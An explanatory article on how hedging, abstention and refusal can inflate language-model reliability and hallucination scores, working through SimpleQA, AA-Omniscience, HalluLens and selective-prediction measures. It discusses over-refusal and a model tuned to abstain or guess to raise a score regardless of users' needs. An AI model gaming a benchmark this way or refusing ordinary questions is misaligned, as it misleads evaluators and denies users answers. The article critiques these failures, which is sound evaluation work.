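# How hedging, abstention and refusal can inflate AI reliability scores

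## How caution can raise a reliability score

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and some of what it writes is false. A plausible, confident falsehood is usually called a hallucination. Developers, buyers and independent testers want a number, called a reliability score, for how far they can trust a model. They usually get it by asking the model a fixed list of factual questions and tallying its replies.

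A score that counts only errors improves each time a model says "I don't know" where it would have been wrong, because an abstention is not an error. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for truthfulness, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. The paper notes that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful, but that in practice people also want informative answers.

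### Abstentions, hedges and refusals

Caution takes several forms, and each can affect a score differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The paper illustrates it with a question asking which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

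A model abstains when it gives no answer because it lacks one or is unsure of it, as in "I don't know who scored." It hedges when it gives an answer but weakens it by expressing doubt ("I think it was Weghorst, but I'm not certain"), being vague, or listing several alternatives. It refuses when it declines a request it judges harmful or disallowed, even if it may be able to answer. For example, it might reply "I can't help with that" when someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed.

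The literature does not reliably distinguish hedging, abstention and refusal. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as refusing to answer and includes stated uncertainty, conflicting conclusions and refusals over potential harm. This broad definition suits a survey of methods but causes problems in scoring. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates recognizing a gap in knowledge from following a safety policy, and argues that mixing them would confound any measure of capability. For example, a model that declines every question about drug doses on policy grounds would appear to know the limits of its pharmacology if both were counted together.

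An abstention is appropriate when the model would probably have been wrong and the reader would have acted on the error, but not when the model had the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports results on a set of formal logic problems. Without an "unknown" option, the small model GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% of the answerable problems right. With that option, it abstained on 69.4% of them. Since it had only got 38.1% wrong before, at least 31 of every 100 problems must have moved from a right answer to an abstention. The paper calls this "Abstention Inflation" and concludes that it has nothing to do with what the model knows. That is probably too strong. Logic problems of this type usually have two possible answers once "unknown" is removed, so guessing gets about half of them right, and some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses.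 Still, the wording of the prompt greatly changed the abstention rate, and a tester who treated that rate as a measure of the model's self-knowledge would be misled.

The value of a hedge depends largely on what the reader does next. "I think it was Weghorst" is useful to someone who will look it up, but less so if the model attaches the same phrase to everything it writes. Wen and colleagues cite a user study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a system and less likely to accept its answers. This helps people when the answer is wrong but harms them when it is right.

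Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on who is asking. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be planning to hurt somebody, or may have just bought bleach and want to know what to keep away from it. Refusing the second person is an over-refusal, which does them a disservice even though the model wrote nothing false or dangerous. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, states explicitly that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that the risks of too much caution are as real as those of harm or dishonesty.

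### The counts and the measures built on them

The simplest grading scheme sorts replies into correct, wrong and abstained. Wei and colleagues use it for SimpleQA, calling the categories "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Hedged answers have no separate category. If the right answer is Weghorst, "I think it was Weghorst" counts as correct because it contains that answer and doesn't contradict it. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect.

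C is the number of correct replies, W the number of wrong replies, A the number of abstentions and N the total number of questions, so N = C + W + A. Most published measures are fractions made from these counts.

- Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, (C + W)/N.
- Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, C/N.
- Selective accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, C/(C + W). Wei and colleagues call this "correct given attempted", and Wen and colleagues call it "reliable accuracy".
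- The hallucination rate among non-correct replies is W/(W + A). It leaves the correct answers out entirely and asks how often, when the model failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one.
- The net score is (C − W)/N. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention is worth zero. Wen and colleagues list it as "effective reliability".

The term "hallucination rate" is ambiguous because different benchmarks divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The version above matches the one in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs on new models, except that the company also includes partial answers in the denominator.

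Three hypothetical models, each given the same 100 questions, show how much the measures can differ. The Guesser answers every question. The Selective model leaves 40 unanswered. The Refuser answers five easy questions and writes "I don't know" for the rest, which are abstentions rather than refusals despite the model's name.

| | Guesser | Selective | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 | 5 |
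| Wrong | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 95 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Accuracy | **50%** | 45% | 5% |
| Selective accuracy | 50% | 75% | **100%** |
| Hallucination rate among non-correct replies | 100% | 27% | **0%** |
| Net score | 0 | **30** | 5 |

Leaving aside coverage, which doesn't measure quality, the Refuser ranks first on two of the four measures, with perfect scores on both. A developer could truthfully advertise that the model never hallucinated and that every answer it gave was correct, even though nearly everyone who asked it a question would get no answer.

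Suppose the Guesser and the Selective model have the same knowledge and differ only in when they answer. Then the Guesser got five right and 35 wrong on the 40 questions where the Selective model abstains. Giving up five right answers to avoid 35 errors looks like a good trade for most purposes. Moving from the Selective model to the Refuser gives up another 40 right answers to avoid 15 errors, which looks like a bad trade for most purposes. Yet selective accuracy and the hallucination rate improve at both steps, so neither measure shows when further abstention stops being worthwhile.

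### The same pattern on a real leaderboard

Real models do this too. Before Artificial Analysis revised its test in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on the leaderboard for accuracy, at 67%, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first for net score, at 44. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards.

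When the model came out, the company reported a net score of −1 in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) and explained that the model declines the vast majority of the questions. If 1% of the non-correct replies were wrong, as published, the model gave wrong answers to about one question in a hundred. With a net score of −1, its accuracy was then at most about 1%, allowing for rounding. Because the net score is below zero, the model was wrong more often than right when it answered, so it doesn't have the invented Refuser's perfect selective accuracy.

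The ranking misled at least one user, who asked on the model's discussion page why it was beating the leading models and offered to advertise its state-of-the-art truthfulness in the documentation. The reply, apparently from the developer, OpenBMB, explained that a small model can get a high "non-hallucination" rate by often saying it does not know, and that the rate needs to be read together with answer rate and accuracy.

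The effect doesn't require a model to abstain on nearly every question. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model in the same family, attempted 29% of the questions. It got 8% of all the questions right and about 21% wrong. Its non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, was 78%. A reader could easily mistake that for the chance that an answer is true, which was about 28%.

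A low hallucination rate can also belong to a model that knows a lot. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' revised test, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. Those two numbers imply that it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the remaining 37%. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model knows a lot and declines the questions it can't answer, or knows very little and declines most questions.

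### The opposite fault

Most measures that favour abstention exist because plain accuracy favours guessing. Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so a model never loses points by guessing. A guess with probability p of being right adds p points on average. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess adds a quarter of a point on average.

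Ravikumar finds this structure in four widely used benchmarks. In the multiple-choice tests MMLU and HellaSwag, even a random guess scores higher on average than abstaining. In HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics), a blind guess is rarely correct, but there is no penalty for trying. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of scoring is one reason hallucination persists.

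In November 2025, the first results from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) showed Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which puts Grok 4's net score at about zero and GPT-5's at about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, as Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the launch, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. The three measures therefore had different winners on the same questions, much as in the invented example.

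Fixing one fault can bring back the other. Wei and colleagues wanted a single number for SimpleQA that would credit both knowledge and restraint, and took the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy, known as an F-score. (A harmonic mean stays low if either of its parts is low.) This disposes of the Refuser, whose F-score is under 10%. But it still pays for bad guesses, a loophole that Wei and colleagues acknowledge. In terms of the counts, the F-score works out as

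F = 2C / (N + C + W).

One more guess, with probability p of being right, adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, on average, 2p to the top, so it raises the F-score, F, whenever p is greater than F/2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right, even though more than four in five guesses near that threshold would have been wrong.

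The net score sets a stricter bar of 50%, because a guess that is more likely wrong than right loses points on average. On hard questions, a model that never answers can therefore rank first again. Ravikumar rescored the eight models in the original SimpleQA results this way and added an imaginary ninth that never answers. All eight scored below zero, so the imaginary model ranked first. GPT-4o, second on accuracy with 38.2% correct, dropped to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong and abstained on the rest. Ravikumar describes a ranking with a never-answering system at the top as "decision-theoretically right and useless as a capability signal". That description is fair. If every available model is wrong more often than right, and an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a person is better off not asking, but the ranking doesn't show which model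 knows more.

### When a score counts as inflated

A reliability score is inflated when it rises although the model has become no more useful to its users, given how bad errors and non-answers are for them. Some users are harmed more by errors and others by non-answers, so the same increase in caution can inflate the score for one group and be a real improvement for another.

Suppose a developer turns the Selective model into the Refuser. The hallucination rate falls from 27% to zero. If an error does users as much harm as a right answer does good, the value of the model's replies drops from 30 points to 5, so the improvement in the hallucination rate is inflated. If an error does three times as much harm, perhaps because users act on the answers without checking, the Selective model is worth 45 − 3 × 15 = 0 points and the Refuser is worth 5, so the improvement is real but small. The two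 models are equally valuable when an error does 40/15, or about 2.7, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

That calculation treats non-answers as harmless, which they seldom are. Deducting a tenth of a point for the time those same users waste on each one would bring the Selective model to −4 and the Refuser to −4.5, again eliminating the improvement.

Guessing can inflate accuracy in the same way. Turning the Selective model into the Guesser raises accuracy from 45% to 50% but adds 35 errors. Users are worse off unless an error does less than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone brainstorming pub-quiz answers might accept that trade-off, but a pharmacist wouldn't.

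How much harm an abstention does depends heavily on what happens next. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with outside tools, where an abstention can send the question on to a search engine. In such a system, an "I don't know" adds a second or two of delay, and a model that abstains at the right moments is useful. This is a reasonable defence of cautious small models, and it partly applies to MiniCPM5-1B. Models of similar size scored between −70 and −89 on the same test, so a system that passed on their answers would have spread many errors. But a model that abstains on almost every question doesn't help the system decide which ones to send to the search engine. Sending every question there would work as well, and a one-line program that always prints "I don't know" would have had a net score of zero, one point higher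 than MiniCPM5-1B's.

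## Checking what a published hallucination rate counts

A reader can check a claim such as "hallucination rate: 11%" with simple arithmetic. This requires the denominator, which is the total by which the publisher divided the number of wrong answers, and the counts of replies that were correct, wrong or gave no answer. Publishers seldom print all of these, but a reader can usually work them out from two published measures. It also helps to apply the same formula to an imaginary model that never answers. If that model gets the best score, the measure alone isn't enough to distinguish a careful model from a useless one.

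### Three hallucination rates from one set of replies

The hallucination rates in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) are easy to check because the paper reports all three counts for two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below give OpenAI's figures. The other rows, and the column for the model that never answers, follow from them.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Never answers |
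|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | **24%** | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% | **0%** |
| Wrong, as a share of non-correct replies | 33% | 99% | **0%** |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | **54%** | 76% | undefined |
| Selective accuracy | **46%** | 24% | undefined |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | **0** |
| F-score | **30%** | 24% | 0% |

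Three of these rows could each be called a "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses false answers as a share of all questions, which it calls the error rate and equates with the rate of hallucination. This is the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. The share of non-correct replies is the chance that the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. The share of answers given is the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one, which is probably what most people take "hallucination rate" to mean.

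The choice of denominator greatly affects the reported improvement. From o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini, the hallucination rate falls by about two thirds if the denominator is all questions or all non-correct replies, but by less than a third if it is the answers given. All of these figures are accurate for the same replies. A user who read "two thirds fewer hallucinations" and then trusted the newer model's answers would find more than half of them false on questions like these.

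o4-mini leads on accuracy and on nothing else. OpenAI's explanation is that guessing when uncertain wins a few extra points of accuracy at the price of many errors, and the table bears this out. If o4-mini were the same model with the brakes off, its 51 extra answers would have brought in two more correct ones and 49 more wrong ones. The two are different models, so that is only a rough picture of the trade. GPT-5-thinking-mini may also have kept back some answers it had right, which the three counts can't reveal.

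The last column shows which measures need to be reported alongside others. The silent model beats both real models on two of the hallucination rates and on the net score, but it comes last on accuracy and the F-score. It has no value for selective accuracy because it gave no answers to divide by, so a publisher has to decide what to print there. A scoring program that replaced the missing value with 100% without flagging the change would put the silent model first on that measure too.

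None of these percentages applies to ordinary use, either. Wei and colleagues kept a question for SimpleQA only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. o4-mini's 75% error rate on questions picked for being difficult doesn't mean that three in four of its everyday answers were false.

### What the F-score still rewards

The F-score ranks GPT-5-thinking-mini first and the silent model last, which is what most people would want. But, as shown earlier, it also rewards any guess whose chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. This threshold is lowest for the worst models. It is about 15% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, 12% for o4-mini, and zero for a model that has not yet got anything right. Even for a perfect model, it never exceeds 50%. Wei and colleagues warn only that a model scoring below 50% should always guess when it is at least 50% sure, but such a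 model would also gain from many guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose GPT-5-thinking-mini replaced all 52 of its abstentions with guesses, one in five of them right. It would then have about 32 correct answers and 68 wrong ones. Its F-score would rise from 30% to 32%, while its errors went from 26 to 68 in every hundred questions. The score was meant to give credit for restraint, and here it rises as the restraint disappears. (The extra answers in the o4-mini comparison were right only about 4% of the time, well under the bar, so the F-score does count them as a loss.)

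### What the graders put in each pile

The counts depend on the grading rules. SimpleQA grades a reply as "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. One question asks for the day, month and year on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold, and the answer is October 23, 2018. The reply "October 2018" is an attempt to answer, but it is graded "not attempted", as is a reply that tells the user to look it up. The 52% in the table may therefore include some vague answers alongside admissions of ignorance, and a model can avoid being marked wrong by answering vaguely or by abstaining.

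A small share of faulty questions in a benchmark has little effect on accuracy but can account for all of a model's non-correct replies. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, looked into the disagreements, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, mostly because of ambiguous questions or sources that contradict each other. Suppose a model answers every question truthfully and the grader marks it wrong on the faulty 3%. Its accuracy is 97%, but because it never abstains, its hallucination rate among non-correct replies is 100%. OpenAI notes that some models now get close to 100% on SimpleQA. For models that strong, a rate computed this way would largely measure mistakes in the answer key.

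### Recovering the counts from two published numbers

*AA-Omniscience* is harder to audit because its leaderboard shows rates and scores rather than counts. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The developers tested them on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. A typical question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop.

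The model under test has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident and to prefer abstaining over giving a wrong answer. Its abstention rate therefore depends on both how well it follows those instructions and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partial, wrong or not attempted. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partial, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is not attempted. The hallucination rate is W / (W + P + A), where W, P and A are the numbers of wrong, partial and not-attempted replies.

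A partial answer, like an abstention, leaves the net score unchanged and lowers the hallucination rate by adding to the denominator. A model can therefore also look reliable by rounding off its answers when unsure, although the effect so far seems modest. In the original paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26% (28% in the launch announcement), which means it got about 22% of questions wrong. The lowest share of questions attempted by any model was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Haiku is almost certainly the model at 42%, which leaves about 4% of questions with partial answers.

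Two of the three measures (accuracy, hallucination rate and net score) are enough to find the shares of right, wrong and other replies. Let a be accuracy, h the hallucination rate and n the net score, all written as fractions. The share of wrong answers is h(1 − a), and it is also a − n. Setting the two equal gives

a = (n + h) / (1 + h).

Artificial Analysis published enough numbers for MiniCPM5-2B to test the method. The model had 8% accuracy and a net score of −12, so it must have got 20% of the questions wrong. Its non-hallucination rate of 78% gives the same result, because 22% of the 92% it didn't get right is also about 20%. The company says the model attempted 29% of the questions, which leaves about 1% for partial answers and rounding. When the figures agree like this, the reader has probably understood the denominator. If they differ by more than rounding allows, one of the numbers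 doesn't mean what its label suggests.

By the same kind of arithmetic, MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy was at most about 1%, and, allowing for rounding, the model gave a full answer, right or wrong, to at most 2.5% of the questions.

The original paper acknowledges a weakness in the net score. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested. The paper describes this case as rare in practice, since no model attempted less than 42% of the questions. Those models did not include MiniCPM5-1B, which came out six months later.

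### Two leaders on the revised test

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, repaired or updated others, and wrote some new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the original paper used. Most models scored lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting rose from a net score of 43 to 46. The company warns against comparing scores across versions, and these differences are not evidence that the models changed.

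Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a hallucination rate of 11% on the new test, got about 59% right and 5% wrong, as worked out earlier. An early November 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy, 68%, but not its hallucination rate. Subtracting its net score of 46 from its accuracy shows that it got 22% wrong, which leaves 10% that were neither right nor wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share it got wrong divided by the share it did not get right, which is 22/32, or about 69%.

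Fable, the most accurate model on the board, makes something up in 69% of the cases where it fails to give the right answer, against 11% for Carbon. That ratio greatly overstates the difference for a user deciding whether to believe an answer, because it leaves out the 68 questions in a hundred that Fable got right. About 24% of Fable's full answers are wrong, against about 7% of Carbon's. Per hundred questions, Fable supplies nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice unless an error does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

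Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate in the same snapshot, at 4%. Argon is not in the top three on net score, where third place is 46. Putting 46 and 4% into the formula gives an upper limit of about 48% on its accuracy. Its actual accuracy could be much lower, and a buyer comparing it with Carbon would need that figure to tell whether Argon is unusually careful or simply answers few questions.

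### Five points for saying nothing

Most people see only a composite score, not the results of individual tests. Artificial Analysis' composite, the Intelligence Index, has nine parts. In version 5.0.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 makes up 15% of the total. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. The Index does not include the test's headline net score.

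A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so it gets the full 5 points out of 100 for that measure. It gets nothing for accuracy and presumably nothing on the other eight tests, which require working code, finished documents or correct answers. Under the same weights, Carbon, the best model on this test, gets about 10.3 of the test's 15 points, and Fable 5.1, the most accurate, gets about 8.4. The model that never answers therefore gets about half of Carbon's score on this test and about three fifths of Fable 5.1's.

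Five points matter little for models at the top of the Index but a great deal for lower-scoring ones, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, which Artificial Analysis announced in November 2026 with a total of 20. Among the smallest models, abstention can decide the order. If the results from the old version of the test carried over, MiniCPM5-1B would earn about 5 points from AA-Omniscience under today's weights. Qwen3.5 0.8B, a model of similar size that guesses at nearly everything and had a net score of −89, would earn about half a point. Some of that gap is deserved, since nearly all of the Qwen model's answers were false. But MiniCPM5-1B would earn its points on a test where it answered almost nothing.

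The non-hallucination rate can also fall when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.1 turned one of its ten non-answers per hundred questions into a correct answer. Its errors would stay at 22, but its non-correct replies would fall from 32 to 31, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. In the Index, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for hallucination, lowering its total from 8.36 to 8.35. The published figures are rounded, so the real change may be closer to zero, but a model that answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes ought to gain something.

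The general rule comes from working out how the two parts change when a model turns a few abstentions into guesses. The guesses raise the Index only if their chance of being right is above

1 / (2(1 − a) + (1 − h)).

The bar is one in three for a model that answers nothing, about 58% for Carbon, and slightly above 100% for Fable 5.1, so no new answer from Fable 5.1 is good enough. Tuning a model to this part of the Index would therefore push a developer to make it guess more when it is weak and abstain more as it gets stronger, regardless of how users value errors. Someone building a composite could avoid most of this by using the net score or another measure whose denominator is all questions, because a correct answer then always counts for the same amount.

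The silent-model check also works for tests that score actions. Another part of the Index, AutomationBench-AA, has AI agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. It checks whether they meet the objectives and whether they break any guardrails (conditions that are true at the start and must stay true). An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails, so a safety score based only on violations would rank it first. Artificial Analysis avoids this by scoring the share of objectives completed, which gives an idle agent zero. Any violation also reduces the score for that task to zero.

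### Asking questions that deserve an answer and questions that don't

All the rates so far count an abstention the same way whether or not the model should have known the answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by using one set of questions that a model ought to answer and another that it ought to decline.

The first set, PreciseWikiQA, has short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume nearly all advanced models saw in training. They expect an ideal model to answer every question accurately, so they count declining to answer as a fault, which they call a false refusal. (This is really abstention, since nothing about the questions is harmful.) The second set, NonExistentRefusal, asks about things that don't exist. In one of their examples of a failure, a model is asked to describe a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse and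 replies with details about its collection of novels. No such shop exists, and the right reply is to admit to having no information about it.

When the two sets are scored separately, caution raises one score and lowers the other. A model that never answers gets a perfect score on the nonexistent things and fails every Wikipedia question, while a model that answers everything fails on the invented bookstores. Averaging the two scores would lose much of the benefit of separating them. With equal weights, the model that never answers would get 50% for the same behaviour that earns it 5 points in the Intelligence Index. The two scores are best reported side by side, along with the share of Wikipedia questions the model declined and the share it got wrong among those it answered. If the model declines more questions as its share of wrong answers falls, at least part of the improvement may come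 from declining the hardest ones.

Counting every declined Wikipedia question as a false refusal is questionable, because a model may not have retained a fact that was in its training data. A model with one billion parameters can't hold all of Wikipedia, so when it answers "I don't know" to a question about the date of a minor battle, that answer is usually accurate. For small models, the false refusal rate will therefore mix needless refusals with correct ones. The rate is a better measure of needless refusal in large models, which are more likely to have retained the fact.

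In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues also count hallucinations differently from the benchmarks above. They call an answer a hallucination if it conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given, whether or not the answer is true. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, although Paris has since hosted the Games. SimpleQA's approach would mark that answer wrong. HalluLens treats it as a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. This distinction makes sense for a developer looking for the cause of an error, but a user who relies on the answer is still misinformed. Two reported hallucination rates may also differ simply because one excludes outdated answers.

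### Where refusals end up

Most factual benchmarks have no separate category for refusals on grounds of harm. AA-Omniscience would grade them "not attempted", like any other reply that gives no answer, and this would lower the hallucination rate. Sometimes the provider's software blocks a request before the model can reply. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and says that questions blocked by every provider may lower a model's scores, though not materially. An auditor of another benchmark should find out whether its publisher counts blocked questions as failures, counts them as abstentions or drops them from N. Dropping them flatters the model most, because they are then left out of every rate.

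A model can't raise its score by refusing if only correct replies earn credit. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published on November 24, scores models this way. Its 544 prompts are tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It defines reliability as producing correct outputs consistently, over repeated runs and over closely related versions of the same task. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 86% on a stricter measure that requires success on all four prompts in a related family.

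By that definition, a refusal or an "I don't know" is a failure to produce the correct output, so the silent model scores zero. The one exception would be a prompt whose correct reply is to decline. This can happen with questions that rest on a false premise, one of the kinds of failure that Kelly and colleagues collected from social media when they planned the benchmark. The definition also gives the same mark to a wrong count of the mugs and an admission that the picture is too blurry. That is acceptable on tasks that almost anyone can do, since there is seldom a good reason to abstain. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, the same scoring would be a return to plain accuracy, which puts o4-mini ahead even though it gets three out of four questions wrong.

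## Comparing models at the same share of questions answered

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and o4-mini answered 99%. Of the questions they answered, they got 46% and 24% right, but these figures cover different sets of questions, and a model tends to answer the ones it finds easy. To compare models more fairly, one can discard the less cautious model's least confident answers until both models have the same share of answers left.

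### Selective prediction

The method comes from selective prediction, which dates back to the 1950s and studies models that may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a system as a pair (f, g), where f produces an answer and g determines whether to release it. Selective risk is the average loss on the answers that g releases. If every error counts the same, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy.

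Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, defined g as a cut-off on each answer's confidence score. The system releases only answers that score above the cut-off. Raising it lowers coverage and, if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct, also lowers the risk. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. The scores don't have to be probabilities, because the curve depends only on how they rank the answers.

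Suppose a model answers ten questions and a tester ranks the answers from most to least confident. In that order, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Each row below includes one more answer.

| Coverage | Answer added | Selective accuracy | Errors as a share of all ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | right | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | right | **100%** | 0% |
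| 40% | wrong | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | right | 80% | 10% |
| 60% | right | **83%** | 10% |
| 70% | wrong | 71% | 20% |
| 80% | right | 75% | 20% |
| 90% | wrong | 67% | 30% |
| 100% | wrong | **60%** | 40% |

The model is the same in every row, but its developer could advertise an accuracy of 100%, 83% or 60% by changing only the cut-off.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out two standard ways to compare systems on such curves. A tester can fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk, or fix the highest acceptable risk and look for the greatest coverage. The second is often more useful to a buyer. For example, a buyer who accepts one wrong answer in five could let this model answer 60% of the questions.

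### What random abstention would achieve

If the tester instead discards four of the ten answers at random, the remaining six contain an average of 3.6 right answers, which is still 60%. Random abstention leaves selective accuracy unchanged on average at any coverage. The number of wrong answers still falls, from 4 to an average of 2.4. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions answered wrongly without improving any decision.

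A model therefore shows self-knowledge only to the extent that it beats random abstention at the same coverage. The Selective model from the first section got 75% of its answers right at 60% coverage. It would have got 50 of the 100 questions right if it had answered them all, so random abstention would have scored 50% on average. Perfect selection would have included all 50 right answers in the 60 it gave, which is 83%. The model's score is about three quarters of the way from the random score to the perfect one.

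The same two limits help compare the OpenAI models. o4-mini got 24 questions in a hundred right. If the tester kept 48 of its answers at random, about 12 would be right. To match the 22 that GPT-5-thinking-mini got right, o4-mini's 48 most confident answers would have to include 22 of its 24 right ones. That is possible but unlikely, so GPT-5-thinking-mini is probably more accurate at that coverage.

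Published counts are rarely enough to compare models at the same share of questions answered. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about, even though the first looks more careful.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested tools that guess people's race from their names, which social scientists use to study discrimination. It compared the guesses with what 17,998 North Carolina voters had reported about themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those. A specialised neural network called pyethnicity labelled all the voters and was right about 78.5%. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, and on the half of voters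 it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time.

The 90.0% figure comes from comparing the tools on the same people, and it suggests that they are about equally good at the names Haiku accepts. When each tool chooses its own names at the same coverage, which is the 94.1% comparison, pyethnicity is clearly better. But that comparison doesn't only measure how well Haiku knows which names it can classify, because 21 of its roughly 50 points of missing labels were explicit refusals. Those may reflect a policy against classifying people by race rather than doubt about the name.

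### Averaging over the whole curve

A tester who doesn't know what coverage users will want can average the selective risk over all coverages. This average is called the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. The AURC in the ten-answer example is 19%. Ranking the answers at random would give 40% on average, and a perfect ranking, with all six right answers first, would give 11%.

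Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking makes up all of the answers counted in the first row, half of those in the second and a third of those in the third. Suppose the first and fourth answers in the example change places, so that the most confident answer is now wrong. The AURC rises from 19% to 37%, almost as bad as a random order, although the error rate is unchanged at every coverage of 40% or more.

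Their alternative divides the errors at each cut-off by all the questions, as in the last column of the table. Averaging that column gives 14% for the original order and 17% after the swap, against 22% for a random order and 10% for a perfect one. They call this measure AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". For a large test with accuracy a, it works out as

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

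AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a random order and 20/24, or 83%, for the original order in the example. The formula shows that AUGRC always improves when accuracy rises at the same AUROC, or AUROC rises at the same accuracy, which isn't always true of AURC.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring the confidence of image classifiers on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method with the better AURC had lower accuracy and was worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A few confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures decided the result. The same could easily happen in a test of language models, since a strong model will be confident about some of SimpleQA's faulty questions.

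Weighting confident errors heavily is reasonable if users will see only the few most confident answers. A tester who knows the coverage in advance doesn't need to average across coverage levels. At a fixed coverage, the ranking is the same whether errors are divided by the answers given or by all questions.

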